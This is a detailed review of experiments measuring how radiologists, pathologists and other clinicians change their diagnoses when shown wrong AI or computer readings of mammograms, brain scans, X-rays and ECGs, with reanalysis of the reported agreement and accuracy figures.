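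Two radiologists, from a pool of three, read each mammogram independently. Across both readings, they changed 168 verdicts from suspicious to clear and only six from clear to suspicious. Ordinary inconsistency would have produced a more even split. Of the 168 verdicts changed to clear, 57 (about a third) were for women who had cancer.

Two of the radiologists then discussed every case that either had flagged, as happens in Swedish screening. After these discussions, the pair missed 39 cancers with the AI that they had caught without it, and caught 16 that they had missed without it. The 39 are 13% of the 307 cancers the pair had found unaided, or 5% of all 758 women. Discussion did not prevent these misses, perhaps because both radiologists could see the same AI score.

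The radiologists rarely abandoned a finding they were sure of. Of the 168 withdrawals, 161 involved mammograms they had rated in the middle of a five-point scale of suspicion. One reader dropped 8% of flags involving calcifications, which appear as bright specks, and 29% of flags involving architectural distortion, a subtle pull in the pattern of the tissue.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In the first, readers move towards the software's balance between missed cancers and false alarms, so one kind of mistake becomes rarer and the other more common. In the second, readers follow the software's errors of every kind and make more mistakes overall. Their results fit the first kind. Before the discussions, the unaided readers had flagged 84% of cancers and cleared 67% of healthy women, while the software alone flagged 69% and cleared 96%. With the AI, the readers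 flagged 78% and cleared 85%, closing about 40% of the gap with the software on cancers and about 60% on healthy women. The British results look similar, with fewer recalls of both women with cancer and healthy women.

Whether such a drift does good depends on how often the readers recall healthy women to begin with. The Swedish radiologists were recalling a third of them, so there were many false alarms to eliminate, though the radiologists also found 23 fewer cancers. In routine screening, radiologists had correctly cleared 98% of the same women, so a 19-point improvement would have been impossible.

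### When AI support helps overall

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the eyes of 12 screening radiologists who read 150 mammograms (half with cancer) both with and without AI. With AI, their accuracy rose from 0.93 to 0.97, measured in the usual way as the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, although either change alone could be due to chance (P = .06 and P = .46).

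With AI, the radiologists fixated on 9.5% of the breast, compared with 11.1% without it, and looked at the tumour for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which it is if the software marks the right place. But searching less of the breast becomes dangerous when the tumour lies in the part that the reader now skips. If the software seldom marks the wrong place, this harm won't be visible in averages over all cases.

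For example, suppose an AI system misses one cancer in ten and readers lose 32 points of sensitivity on those cancers, as the British readers did. Their overall sensitivity falls by 3.2 points. If the AI also helps them catch an extra 4% of the other nine tenths, they gain 3.6 points and come out slightly ahead. The overall result would not show that they were now missing cancers they used to catch.

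Pesapane contrasts the British results with a favourable study from the same month, which Hall (2026) describes in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*. In that study, 60 general radiologists working with AI raised their cancer detection rate to about that of breast specialists. Pesapane thinks the person reading beside the software explains the difference. The choice of cases is a simpler explanation, since Taib and colleagues selected theirs so that the AI would often be wrong.

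### Residents who changed their ratings

Pesapane also advises trainees to form their own opinion before they open the AI's output, though doing so made little difference to the specialists in his Milan experiment. Cîrlig and colleagues had ten Romanian trainees assign BI-RADS categories to 223 breasts without AI. Four weeks later, the trainees read the same breasts again with their original category and the AI's output on screen, and changed the category in 216 of 2,230 readings (9.7%).

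Of those changes, 131 brought the category closer to the specialists' consensus and 80 took it further away. Any change from a correct category to an incorrect one is a move away, so there were at most 80 of these, or 3.6% of all readings. The residents had matched the specialists exactly in 46.6% of their first readings, about 1,040, so they gave up at most 8% of their right answers. The true figure is probably lower, since some of the 80 must have been already wrong before the change.

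The changes mostly followed the software. When it reported no findings, residents lowered the category 67 times and raised it 12 times. When it reported high suspicion, they raised the category 63 times and lowered it three times. For 70 of the 216 changes, residents said they trusted the AI over their own first judgment, even though the software had analysed only two-dimensional images and they also had tomosynthesis, which shows the breast in thin layers. Residents changed their first answer in 3.6% of readings when they had been very sure of it, and in 27.0% when they had rated their confidence at two out of five.

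No group of residents reread the cases without AI, so some of these changes, good and bad, may have come from a second look. A second look may also explain some of the change in the residents' confidence, which rose in 372 readings and fell in 57. Their exact agreement with the specialists went from 46.6% to 47.6%.

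## Wrong AI findings on brain scans, X-rays and other images

A brain aneurysm is a bulge in an artery wall that can burst and cause a dangerous bleed. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) measured what radiologists do when commercial software marks an aneurysm that isn't there. Nine radiologists each read 20 magnetic resonance scans of the brain's arteries twice, once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart.

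Half of the scans carried a false mark that the software itself had made, usually on a looping vessel or on a harmless widening where an artery branches. In each session, the readers used the software for one set of scans and worked alone on the other. They swapped the sets in the second session, so practice should have helped them about equally with and without the software. Kim and colleagues probably made the marks more persuasive than usual by first showing the readers five scans on which the software was right and telling them to look at its marks before the original images.

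Readers rated each stretch of artery from 1 (aneurysm certainly absent) to 4 (certainly present) and said whether the patient needed another scan. With ten false marks and three readers at each level of experience, each group made 30 ratings per condition.

| Readers | "Certainly absent", without AI | "Certainly absent", with AI | Follow-up scans, without AI | Follow-up scans, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
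| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

The inexperienced readers were residents with a year or less of neuroradiology experience. In all groups, most of the ratings that went up were for arteries that the same reader had called certainly normal without the AI, so the marks didn't only affect borderline cases. The four-rating drop in the middle group could be due to chance (P = .18).

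A resident who changes a rating from "certainly absent" to "likely absent" is less sure but still right. When Kim and colleagues counted only ratings of 3 or 4 as a diagnosis of aneurysm, the false marks did no clear harm. The residents' specificity fell from 81% to 66%, but this could be due to chance (P = .20), and specificity across all nine readers was 79% both times.

The result was different for follow-up scans, which residents recommended at 33% of the false marks when they could not see the mark and at 73% when they could, an excess of 40 percentage points. The marks changed the decision in 12 of the 20 readings that would otherwise have ended without a follow-up. All of the extra scans were MRIs. Recommendations for catheter angiography, an invasive test in which a doctor threads a tube into the arteries, stayed at one. With the AI, the residents had some doubt about 23 arteries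 and recommended a scan 22 times, so they apparently followed up almost anything they couldn't rule out. A false mark can therefore lead to an unnecessary scan even if the doctor thinks it is probably wrong.

Some of the more experienced readers gave another reason for ordering such scans. Two radiologists said that in practice they would feel compelled by the legal risk to follow up an artery marked by the AI, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. One reader added that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of a positive AI finding, and the radiologist then has to justify disagreeing with it. The experiment carried no legal risk, so the very experienced group's steady results may understate how many scans they would order at work.

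False positives would be common in routine use. Kim and colleagues assume that 2% of people scanned have an aneurysm and that the software flags 91.2% of those people and 16.5% of everyone else. On those assumptions, for every 10,000 people scanned, the software would correctly flag about 180 and wrongly flag about 1,620.

The software also helped the residents, who found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Kim and colleagues did not test what happens when the software misses an aneurysm. Many of the people reading the scans worried little about misses because they assumed the software's makers had tuned it to catch nearly every aneurysm, so they might not search carefully for any it missed.

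### Chest X-rays and the patient's file

If radiologists follow the AI partly to protect themselves legally, they should follow it more when its answer stays in the patient's file. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked six radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and to say each time whether the patient needed a CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The researchers excluded one radiologist from the analysis because he or she had guessed that the experiment might be about the readers' own behaviour.

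The radiologists did the first reading without AI. In the other three, they believed they were testing different AI programs, but the researchers had written all the results themselves and made 12 of the 90 wrong. For one reading, they told the radiologists that the results would be kept on file, and for another, that the results would not be saved. In the last reading, the results were again kept on file, and the "program" also drew a box around anything it called abnormal.

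| AI result | Missed cancers that the AI called normal | CT scans for clear lungs that the AI called abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Not kept | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Kept on file, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI results changed decisions. When the AI's answer stayed on file without a box on the image, agreement with the wrong answer was 30 percentage points higher than without AI for the missed cancers and 35 points higher for the false alarms. Of the decisions that would have been right without AI, the wrong answer changed 31% for the missed cancers and 71% for the false alarms. The share was larger for the false alarms because half of them would have led to a CT scan anyway, which left fewer right decisions to change.

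The effect of keeping the AI's results on file is much less certain. The AI wrongly called only four cancers normal, which gave 20 readings per condition, and raised a false alarm on only eight clear X-rays, which gave 40. (The percentages are estimates from a statistical model, so they don't correspond to whole numbers of readings. One missed cancer in 20 readings would be 5%, not 2.7%.) The difference between 86.0% and 80.5% was statistically significant (P = .03), but it is only about two of the 40 readings. For missed cancers, the difference between keeping and deleting the results could be due to chance (P = .13). Nobody in the experiment could be sued, so keeping the results may matter more in a hospital, but Bernstein and colleagues' data can't show whether it does.

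The box seemed to reduce missed cancers from 33.0% to 20.7%, even though the AI never drew one on an X-ray it had wrongly called normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved the radiologists effort, which they could then spend on the X-rays without boxes. But the box always came in the final session, when the radiologists were seeing the same 90 X-rays for the fourth time, and familiarity might have helped them just as much.

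False alarms had the opposite effect on the British mammogram readers, who recalled fewer of the healthy women the software had flagged than they had without its help. The British readers had to decide whether to recall a woman for further tests, whereas these radiologists only had to say yes or no to a CT scan for patients described as smokers aged 55 to 75. An experimenter also read each AI result aloud to them over a video call. It may be harder to dismiss an alarm in front of the person who has just announced it than to ignore an outline on a screen.

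Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026) tested real AI software in *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*. Thirteen American physicians looked for eight kinds of abnormality in 750 ultrasound images, with and without the software. They went along with it 70% of the time when it missed an abnormality and 76% of the time when it raised a false alarm.

Morisset and colleagues do not report the physicians' unaided error rates on the images that the AI got wrong. Across all images, the unaided physicians missed 46% of abnormalities and raised false alarms on 19% of normal findings. If the images that the AI got wrong were typical, excess agreement would be 24 percentage points for misses and 57 for false alarms. Both figures are probably too high, because those images are likely to be harder than average for people too. Overall, the AI raised the physicians'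 sensitivity from 54% to 88%.

### Advice labelled as human or AI

Doctors might follow wrong AI advice because they defer to computers or because they defer to any confident second opinion. To separate these explanations, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave doctors identical advice under different labels. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in them. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients from an X-ray, a short history and a suggested diagnosis. The researchers told some doctors that the suggestions came from an AI model called CHEST-AI, and others that they came from an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson. Human experts had actually prepared all the suggestions, and each doctor received wrong advice on two randomly chosen cases.

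Whether the advice was labeled as coming from AI made no significant difference to how often either group reached the right diagnosis. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from AI but followed it about as often, so doctors' opinions of AI advice are a poor guide to whether they follow it.

Gaube and colleagues found that 27.5% of radiologists accepted both wrong suggestions and 28.3% rejected both. The remaining 44.2% must have accepted one, which implies that radiologists agreed with the wrong advice 50% of the time. Among the other doctors, 41.7% accepted both and 17.3% rejected both, which implies an agreement rate of 62%.

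Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who accepted both wrong suggestions "susceptible", but two cases are too few to tell a susceptible doctor from an unlucky one. If every radiologist had an even chance of accepting each wrong suggestion, 25% would accept both, 25% would reject both and 50% would accept one. The actual figures are close to that. The other doctors were only slightly more consistent than chance predicts. None of the characteristics that Gaube and colleagues measured, including years of practice, significantly predicted which doctors would be misled.

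None of the doctors diagnosed the cases without advice, so the study can't show how often they would have made the same mistakes on their own. Radiologists were right about 40 percentage points more often with correct advice than with incorrect advice, and the other doctors about 38 points more often. The researchers chose anew for each doctor which cases came with incorrect advice, so differences in difficulty between X-rays can't explain those gaps, but the benefit of correct advice may account for part of them. The gaps were large on two X-rays chosen to test known blind spots, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs, where some doctors would probably have missed the disease even without incorrect advice.

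The scoring also credited doctors with a correct diagnosis whenever they disagreed with a wrong suggestion, even if their alternative was wrong too. The true error rates were therefore probably higher than reported, but this doesn't affect the agreement rates of 50% and 62%.

### Fracture software that was often wrong

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 94 student and qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays and, in Britain, sometimes also report on them. Each judged whether three X-ray examinations of an arm or hand showed anything wrong. They answered first unaided, again after seeing a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and a third time after seeing the AI's verdict and its confidence as a percentage. The software had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations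 in the study.

On the examinations that the AI got wrong, accuracy fell from 62.3% before any feedback to 57.5% at the end. Students' accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4%, and qualified radiographers' from 68.6% to 64.3%. Because there were only two possible answers, every wrong answer on these examinations matched the AI's. The wrong-advice agreement rate was therefore about 43%, but 38% of answers had already matched the AI's before any feedback.

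That is a much smaller effect than in the chest X-ray experiments, and the participants may have noticed how poor the software was. Their average trust in AI fell from about 4 out of 5 to about 3.3 by the end. They were also relatively well placed to spot the AI's errors, because before seeing any feedback they did better on the examinations that it got wrong (62%) than on those it got right (49%).

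The study may understate how much accuracy fell when the AI was wrong. Participants gave their first answers image by image but their last answer for the whole examination, after seeing every view. The extra views should have raised accuracy, offsetting some of the fall. For the same reason, they probably account for some of the 13-point gain when the AI was right.

The sample is also too small to show much about the difference between students and qualified staff. The final figures for wrong AI feedback rest on 92 answers, 53 of them from students, so a fall of 4.8 percentage points is only four or five answers. Rainey and colleagues list 26 correct answers from students and 22 from radiographers, but give the total as 52 instead of 48. That discrepancy is about as large as the effect. More than two fifths of the participants also used a mobile phone, on which a fine fracture is hard to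 see.

Experienced radiologists can overrule fracture software when they see it is wrong. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a test on children with osteogenesis imperfecta (brittle bone disease), a majority of the radiologists contradicted the AI in 86 instances and were right in 76. This count excludes wrong AI answers that most of the radiologists accepted, so it does not measure how often they resisted bad advice.

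### Ear images and ordinary inconsistency

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to separate some of the changes that doctors ordinarily make between two readings from those made by adopting wrong AI advice. Three professors of ear medicine and ten residents diagnosed 100 images of the eardrum and, three months later, diagnosed the same images with an AI suggestion on screen. For the main diagnosis, they chose between chronic infection, fluid behind the eardrum, and neither.

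Across the 1,300 pairs of readings, 384 answers went from wrong to right and 46 (3.5%) went from right to wrong. The 3.5% is not the rate at which the AI misled clinicians, because in 33 of the 46 pairs the clinician's first answer had matched the AI's. Since that answer was right, the clinicians who changed it were going against correct advice. Yi and colleagues attribute these 33 changes to the clinicians' own inconsistency over the three months.

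Only the other 13 could be cases where a clinician gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Even in some of these, the clinician may have switched to the third diagnosis, which neither the clinician nor the AI had proposed. The 13 make up 1% of all readings, a low figure mainly because the AI was wrong on only five of the 100 images.

A more useful denominator is the number of readings in which the clinician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Yi and colleagues do not report this number directly, but their other figures put it between 41 and 46. In 33 readings (not the 33 inconsistent answers above), clinicians whose first answer differed from the AI's rejected its suggestion and finished with the correct diagnosis. At most five of these readings involved correcting an earlier mistake, so clinicians kept a correct first answer in at least 28. They gave one up in another 13, which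 means they abandoned a correct answer about 30% of the time when the AI contradicted it.

Inconsistency alone is unlikely to explain why clinicians abandoned a right answer in 30% of the readings where the AI contradicted them. When the AI agreed with a right first answer, they still changed to a wrong one in 33 of roughly 790 readings, or 4%. That baseline is probably too low for the contradicted readings, because people probably waver more on images that the AI gets wrong, and an AI that agrees with them may make them less likely to change their answers. The gap is still wide, but the evidence is limited because all of the AI's errors came from the same five images.

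Professors were not clearly better than residents at resisting wrong AI suggestions. They accepted the AI's suggestion in 66% of disagreements, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. But professors gave up 15 of 236 correct first answers (6.4%), compared with 11 of 325 (3.4%) for senior residents and 20 of 272 (7.4%) for junior residents. These counts include the inconsistent answers, and only three professors took part.

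Overall, the gain was far larger than the loss. In 379 of the 384 corrections, the clinician replaced a wrong first answer with the AI's right one. Everyone worked without AI first, so three more months of training may explain some of the improvement, but the AI was 95% accurate, while the clinicians' initial accuracy ranged from 54% to 79%.

### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

Pathologists estimating the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample can shift their estimate towards an AI's answer without fully adopting it. Laboratories need this estimate before some genetic tests, because a sample with too few tumour cells can give a falsely negative result. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate this percentage in 20 images. Two weeks later,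 the same experts estimated it again with a real AI system. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing.

In 38 of the 560 readings with AI, an expert moved from the correct side of the 25% line to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI. In 29, an expert moved from the wrong side to the correct side, again in agreement with the AI. The AI therefore caused more errors at this line than it corrected, although the experts' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. Both can happen because a small change across the line counts as much as a large one. If the true figure is 30%, an expert who drops from 26% to 24% has made an error, while one who improves from 80% to 50% stays on the same side.

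Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 switches as a 7% "automation bias rate", but the denominator again includes readings in which the AI was right. If the AI was on the wrong side of 25% for five of the 20 images, for example, the 38 switches came from 140 readings and the rate was 27%. They note that 7% is within the 6% to 11% range that an earlier review found in other specialties, but this comparison means little unless the AI systems in those studies were wrong about equally often. Ordinary inconsistency probably caused some of the switches too.

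The experts made half of their estimates under a ten-second countdown. They switched their answers in 19 of 280 readings with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. The average error in the switched answers was larger under time pressure (27.8 percentage points against 19.4), which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as more severe bias. But with only 19 switched answers in each group and widely varying errors, the difference could easily be due to chance.

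*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), the fuller analysis, measures how much the AI influenced each estimate. On average, raising the AI's figure by 10 points raised the expert's final figure by 4.4 points. The increase was 4.8 points with the countdown and 4.1 without it. It was 3.0 points when the AI was further from the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 7.4 when the AI was closer. The experts apparently had some sense of when to distrust the AI, but the difference is probably exaggerated, because a person whose first estimate was badly off would tend to get nearer the truth on a second attempt, and therefore nearer an accurate AI, even without seeing the AI's answer.

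More experienced experts were less influenced by the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (copying it), experts with more than 15 years of practice scored about 0.18 lower than those with under five, after Rosbach and colleagues adjusted for confidence. Only two of the 28 experts had practised for under five years, so most of the evidence for this trend comes from the other 26.

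## Experiments with wrong computer readings of ECGs

An ECG records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the chest, arms and legs. The standard version shows this activity from twelve angles, called leads, as lines that rise and fall with each beat. A reader works out the rhythm from the spacing of the waves and checks their shape for signs of a heart attack, a thickened heart wall or a fault in the tissue that carries the signal. ECG machines have long printed a suggested diagnosis on the tracing, such as "atrial fibrillation", an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke.

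The printed diagnosis is often wrong. Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025), in *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, found errors in about 39% of automatic readings from 526 patients. For example, a program can mistake the irregular rhythm caused by an occasional extra heartbeat for atrial fibrillation. Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, found that this happened often in Swedish patient records.

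### How well clinicians read ECGs alone

Doctors also misread many ECGs. *Accuracy of Physicians' Electrocardiogram Interpretations* (Cook and colleagues, 2020) pooled 78 studies with more than 10,000 participants. According to a summary by NEJM Journal Watch, medical students read 42% of ECGs correctly, residents 56%, practising physicians 69%, and cardiologists and cardiology trainees 75%.

Individual studies' results ranged from 4% to 95%, and much of that range must come from the choice of tracings. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence-powered smartphone application in the UK clinical settings* (2025), 92% of 76 health professionals recognized a heart attack at the front of the heart, but only 38% recognized a blockage of the left main coronary artery. The AI application read all eight kinds of ECG correctly. In *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Electrocardiogram Interpretation*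 (Akalu, Nigatu and colleagues, 2025), residents in Addis Ababa averaged 29.4% on 15 ECGs.

With unaided error rates this high, coincidental agreement with wrong printouts is likely to be common.

### Agreement doubled and accuracy barely fell

Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) measured coincidental agreement directly in *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*. Thirty internal medicine residents read 23 ECGs, divided into two sets of equal difficulty. One group read set A without the computer's reading and set B with it, and the other group did the reverse. Cardiologists decided which of the computer's readings were wrong.

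| | Printout hidden | Printout shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the computer when it was wrong | 34.6% | 67.7% | +33.1 points |
| Residents' accuracy when the computer was wrong | 56.7% | 48.3% | −8.4 points |
| Residents' accuracy when the computer was right | 53% | 68% | +15 points |

The wrong-advice agreement rate of 67.7% is one of the highest from any experiment with real software, but about half of it is coincidental. The excess is 33.1 percentage points out of a possible 65.4, so the share moved is 51%. This is close to the 45% and 54% for British mammogram readers whose software had failed to mark a cancer.

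Accuracy, however, fell by only 8.4 points, and the fall could be due to chance (P = .131). Some residents probably exchanged their own mistakes for the computer's, which would raise agreement with wrong readings without lowering accuracy, but this doesn't fully explain why agreement doubled. If each tracing had a single answer, then without the printout 56.7% of readings were right, 34.6% matched the computer's mistake, and 8.7% were wrong in some other way. Even if all of that 8.7% had switched to the computer's mistake, along with the 8.4% that were no longer right, agreement would have reached just 51.7%, well short of double.

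Residents were right 48.3% of the time and reportedly agreed with a wrong reading 67.7% of the time. These figures add up to 116%, so residents must sometimes have been right while agreeing with a wrong reading.

That is possible because a tracing can have several findings, and Tsai and colleagues scored accuracy finding by finding. Suppose an ECG shows a slow heartbeat and a blocked conduction pathway, and the computer reports both but also reports an old heart attack that never happened. A resident who copies all three has agreed with a wrong reading but has also identified both true findings. If the resident's score counts true findings, reporting the false heart attack does not lower it.

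The error could still harm the patient, since a heart attack wrongly entered in the medical record may lead to more tests or years of medication. The agreement rate captures this kind of error better than the accuracy score. However, it overstates the harm if readers take it as the share of ECGs that residents got entirely wrong because of the computer. The 8-point fall in accuracy is a closer estimate of that share, but with 30 residents and 23 tracings it is too imprecise to distinguish a negligible loss from a substantial one.

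Without help, the residents did about as well on the ECGs that the computer misread (56.7%) as on those it read correctly (53%), so the computer's errors in this experiment did not fall on tracings that people found especially hard. The residents were right often enough unaided that wrong readings could have lowered their accuracy substantially. The small loss is therefore more reassuring than it would be on a set of very difficult ECGs.

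### Invented errors in Brno

Novotny, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, ran a much larger experiment at the University Hospital in Brno, Czech Republic. They recruited 15 junior cardiology fellows and 15 fellows from other branches of internal medicine, all of whom read ECGs as part of their emergency department duties. Each fellow read the same 100 ECGs three times, at four-week intervals, for a total of 9,000 readings.

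In one round, the fellows read ECGs with no proposed diagnosis. In another, each ECG came with a single proposed diagnosis, which the fellow could confirm or replace. The researchers had deliberately made half of these proposals wrong. Half of the fellows started with the unaided round and half with the single-proposal round, so practice should have affected both rounds about equally. The last round for every fellow offered four proposed diagnoses for each ECG, one of them correct.

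Cardiology fellows agreed with 30.7% of the wrong computer readings, and the other fellows with 42.3%. This difference could be due to chance (P = .13), and the two groups had similar experience, averaging 36 and 28 months. When the reading was correct, they agreed with it 89.6% and 87.5% of the time, and the cardiology fellows lost their usual advantage in accuracy. Correct suggestions similarly evened out accuracy among the radiologists whom Dratsch and colleagues tested with mammograms.

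Novotny and colleagues do not report coincidental agreement, but a regression analysis roughly indicates how much harm the wrong proposals did. It compares the odds of a correct reading (correct readings divided by incorrect ones) under each condition with the odds when the proposal was wrong. If agreeing with a correct proposal counts as a correct reading, the fellows correctly read roughly 89% of the ECGs that came with one. Combining that figure with the odds ratios gives their approximate accuracy under the other conditions.

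| Proposals shown | Odds ratio | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One, wrong | 1 (reference) | 42% |
| None | 1.40 | 50% |
| Four, one of them right | 4.43 | 76% |
| One, right | 10.87 | 89% |

These accuracies are rough because the regression also adjusts for the fellows' specialty, experience and confidence. Still, wrong proposals lowered accuracy by roughly 8 percentage points compared with no proposal, about the same as in the experiment by Tsai and colleagues. The two results are even closer in odds, since the fall from 56.7% to 48.3% in the Tsai experiment also corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.40. With many more readings, the Brno result is statistically significant, but its margin of error appears to assume that all 9,000 readings were independent, when they came from only 30 people.

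The 8-point loss is much smaller than the average agreement rate of 37%. The simplest explanation is that fewer than a quarter of the fellows' agreements with a wrong proposal replaced a right answer, and that in the other cases the fellow would have been wrong anyway, though perhaps with a different answer.

The Brno team has also published much larger figures, with wrong proposals lowering accuracy by 43% among cardiology fellows and 59% among the others. These falls cannot be relative to unaided accuracy, because a drop of about half from an unaided 50% would give an odds ratio of around 3, and the odds ratio from the regression is between 1.23 and 1.60. They do fit a comparison with accuracy under right proposals, when the fellows were correct nearly nine times out of ten. The figures therefore include the effect of losing correct advice as well as that of receiving wrong advice, like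 the falls in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

The fellows in Brno agreed with wrong diagnoses only about half as often as the residents who saw real machine errors. The origin of the errors probably helps explain the difference. A computer tends to confuse patterns that resemble each other, and people confuse some of the same ones. Researchers who choose a wrong diagnosis themselves may pick one that a trained reader can easily dismiss. If so, coincidental agreement was also lower in Brno, and the effect of the advice may have been similar in the two experiments. Excess agreement among the fellows outside cardiology could have been as high as 42 points, compared with 33 for Tsai's residents.

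The fellows also had good reason to be suspicious, because half of the proposals were wrong. They received no feedback, but anyone who can read an ECG would have noticed some of the mistakes. Doctors may be less wary of real machines, which are wrong less than half the time on most kinds of ECG.

Wrong proposals created some doubt. Cardiology fellows who gave the right diagnosis despite a wrong proposal rated their confidence at 7.8 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.4 when the proposal was right. But confidence was only weakly correlated with being correct in every condition (0.12 to 0.23, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Cardiology fellows were also more confident than the other participants when their answer was dangerously wrong, which the researchers defined as an error likely to leave an urgent condition untreated or to cause unnecessary and possibly harmful treatment. Asking doctors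 how sure they are would therefore identify few of the readings in which a wrong printout had misled them.

### Four suggestions instead of one

Accuracy was highest of the three rounds, at an estimated 76%, when readers saw four proposals. Novotny and colleagues suggest that a list keeps readers from fixing on a single diagnosis and encourages more deliberate reasoning. They recommend that machines print several possible diagnoses.

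The fellows' good results have simpler explanations. They knew that one of the four diagnoses was correct, so they were answering a multiple-choice question instead of an open one. A fellow who recognized half of the ECGs and guessed at random on the rest would score about 63%, and ruling out one or two implausible options would raise this further. They were also looking at the same 100 tracings for the third time, and had seen the right diagnosis printed on half of them in the single-proposal round.

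Fellows also adopted wrong suggestions when they were given the list. They had to select one of the four proposals, so every error in that round meant selecting a wrong one. By the same rough estimate, this happened in about 24% of readings. That is lower than the 37% who agreed with a single wrong proposal, but the comparison is biased in the list's favor because the list always included the right answer.

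*Demographic-Aware Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection Pretraining for Equitable Rare Cardiac Diagnosis* (2026) describes a test in which cardiologists read ECGs with a model's five most likely diagnoses beside the tracing. They were more accurate than cardiologists working without AI, with or without time pressure, and the list shortened diagnosis by an average of 36 seconds. This supports the idea that lists help on the whole, but it doesn't show what doctors do when all five diagnoses are wrong. A longer list could make that situation rarer but more dangerous, because a reader who assumes the answer is on the list has less reason to look beyond it.

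### When the reading stays the same and the treatment changes

These figures all concern the diagnosis a doctor writes down. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, also asked what the doctor would do next. At teaching conferences, 105 residents in internal and emergency medicine heard a brief description of a patient and took a handout from a concealed stack. Every handout had the same ECG, but some included an incorrect computer reading of acute ischemia (too little blood reaching part of the heart muscle), while the others had no computer reading.

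The false printout had no significant effect on how the residents interpreted the ECG (P = .62). But 30% of those who saw it recommended revascularization, a procedure to reopen or bypass blocked arteries, compared with 10% of those who did not see it. The printout therefore changed the recommendations of about 22% of the residents who would otherwise not have recommended the procedure (20 of every 90).

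The difference was also present among residents who made the same diagnosis. Of those who misread the ECG as showing ischemia, 54% recommended revascularization if the computer printout contained the same error and 25% if there was no printout (P = .048). The printout apparently made residents more willing to act on their mistake, perhaps because it served as a second opinion that turned a suspicion into grounds for an invasive procedure. A study that recorded only diagnoses would have treated these residents' agreement with the computer as coincidental and concluded that the printout did no harm.

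Subtracting coincidental agreement can correct for chance, but it can therefore also understate the influence of wrong advice. A related effect appeared in the aneurysm experiment by Kim and colleagues, where false marks led residents to order many more follow-up scans without clearly increasing the number of aneurysms they diagnosed.

How far this generalizes is uncertain, because everyone read the same ECG. The study found no change in interpretations, but it could easily have missed a real shift of ten percentage points, because each group had roughly 50 residents if the two were about equal in size. The evidence that recommendations for revascularization rose (P = .01) is stronger than the evidence that interpretations stayed the same.

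In an earlier experiment, *The Effects of Computer-assisted Electrocardiographic Interpretation on Physicians' Diagnostic Decisions*, Hillson, Connelly and Liu (1995) gave 40 family doctors and general internists in Minnesota ten short case histories, each based on a real visit and accompanied by an ECG. Half of the doctors also received the computer's report on each ECG. The computer misread the rhythm on two of the ECGs. According to Lindow and colleagues, only 24% of the doctors corrected one of these errors and 10% corrected the other.

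The group that saw reports had only about 20 doctors, so those percentages represent about five doctors and two doctors. Taken alone, they suggest that up to 76% and 90% of doctors accepted a wrong rhythm, though many of them might have missed the correct rhythm even without the report, especially if it was unusual. But Hillson and colleagues found that doctors with the report were more likely to give diagnoses that matched it, including when it was wrong, so some of the agreement was due to the computer.

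The reports also helped doctors match the original clinical diagnosis more often, particularly in two cases with uncommon diagnoses that the report mentioned, and cut the time they spent on each ECG by 15 seconds, or 25%. Doctors might have saved that time by skipping checks that are unnecessary when the report is correct. On the two misread rhythms, those checks would have been their main chance of noticing the error.

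### Newer AI readers

In these older experiments, the computer readings came from software that followed rules written by engineers, or researchers typed the readings themselves. Modern systems learn from hundreds of thousands of ECGs and can detect diseases that cardiologists struggle to see on a tracing. Trials of these systems have mostly measured whether they help, and few have examined what happens when they are wrong.

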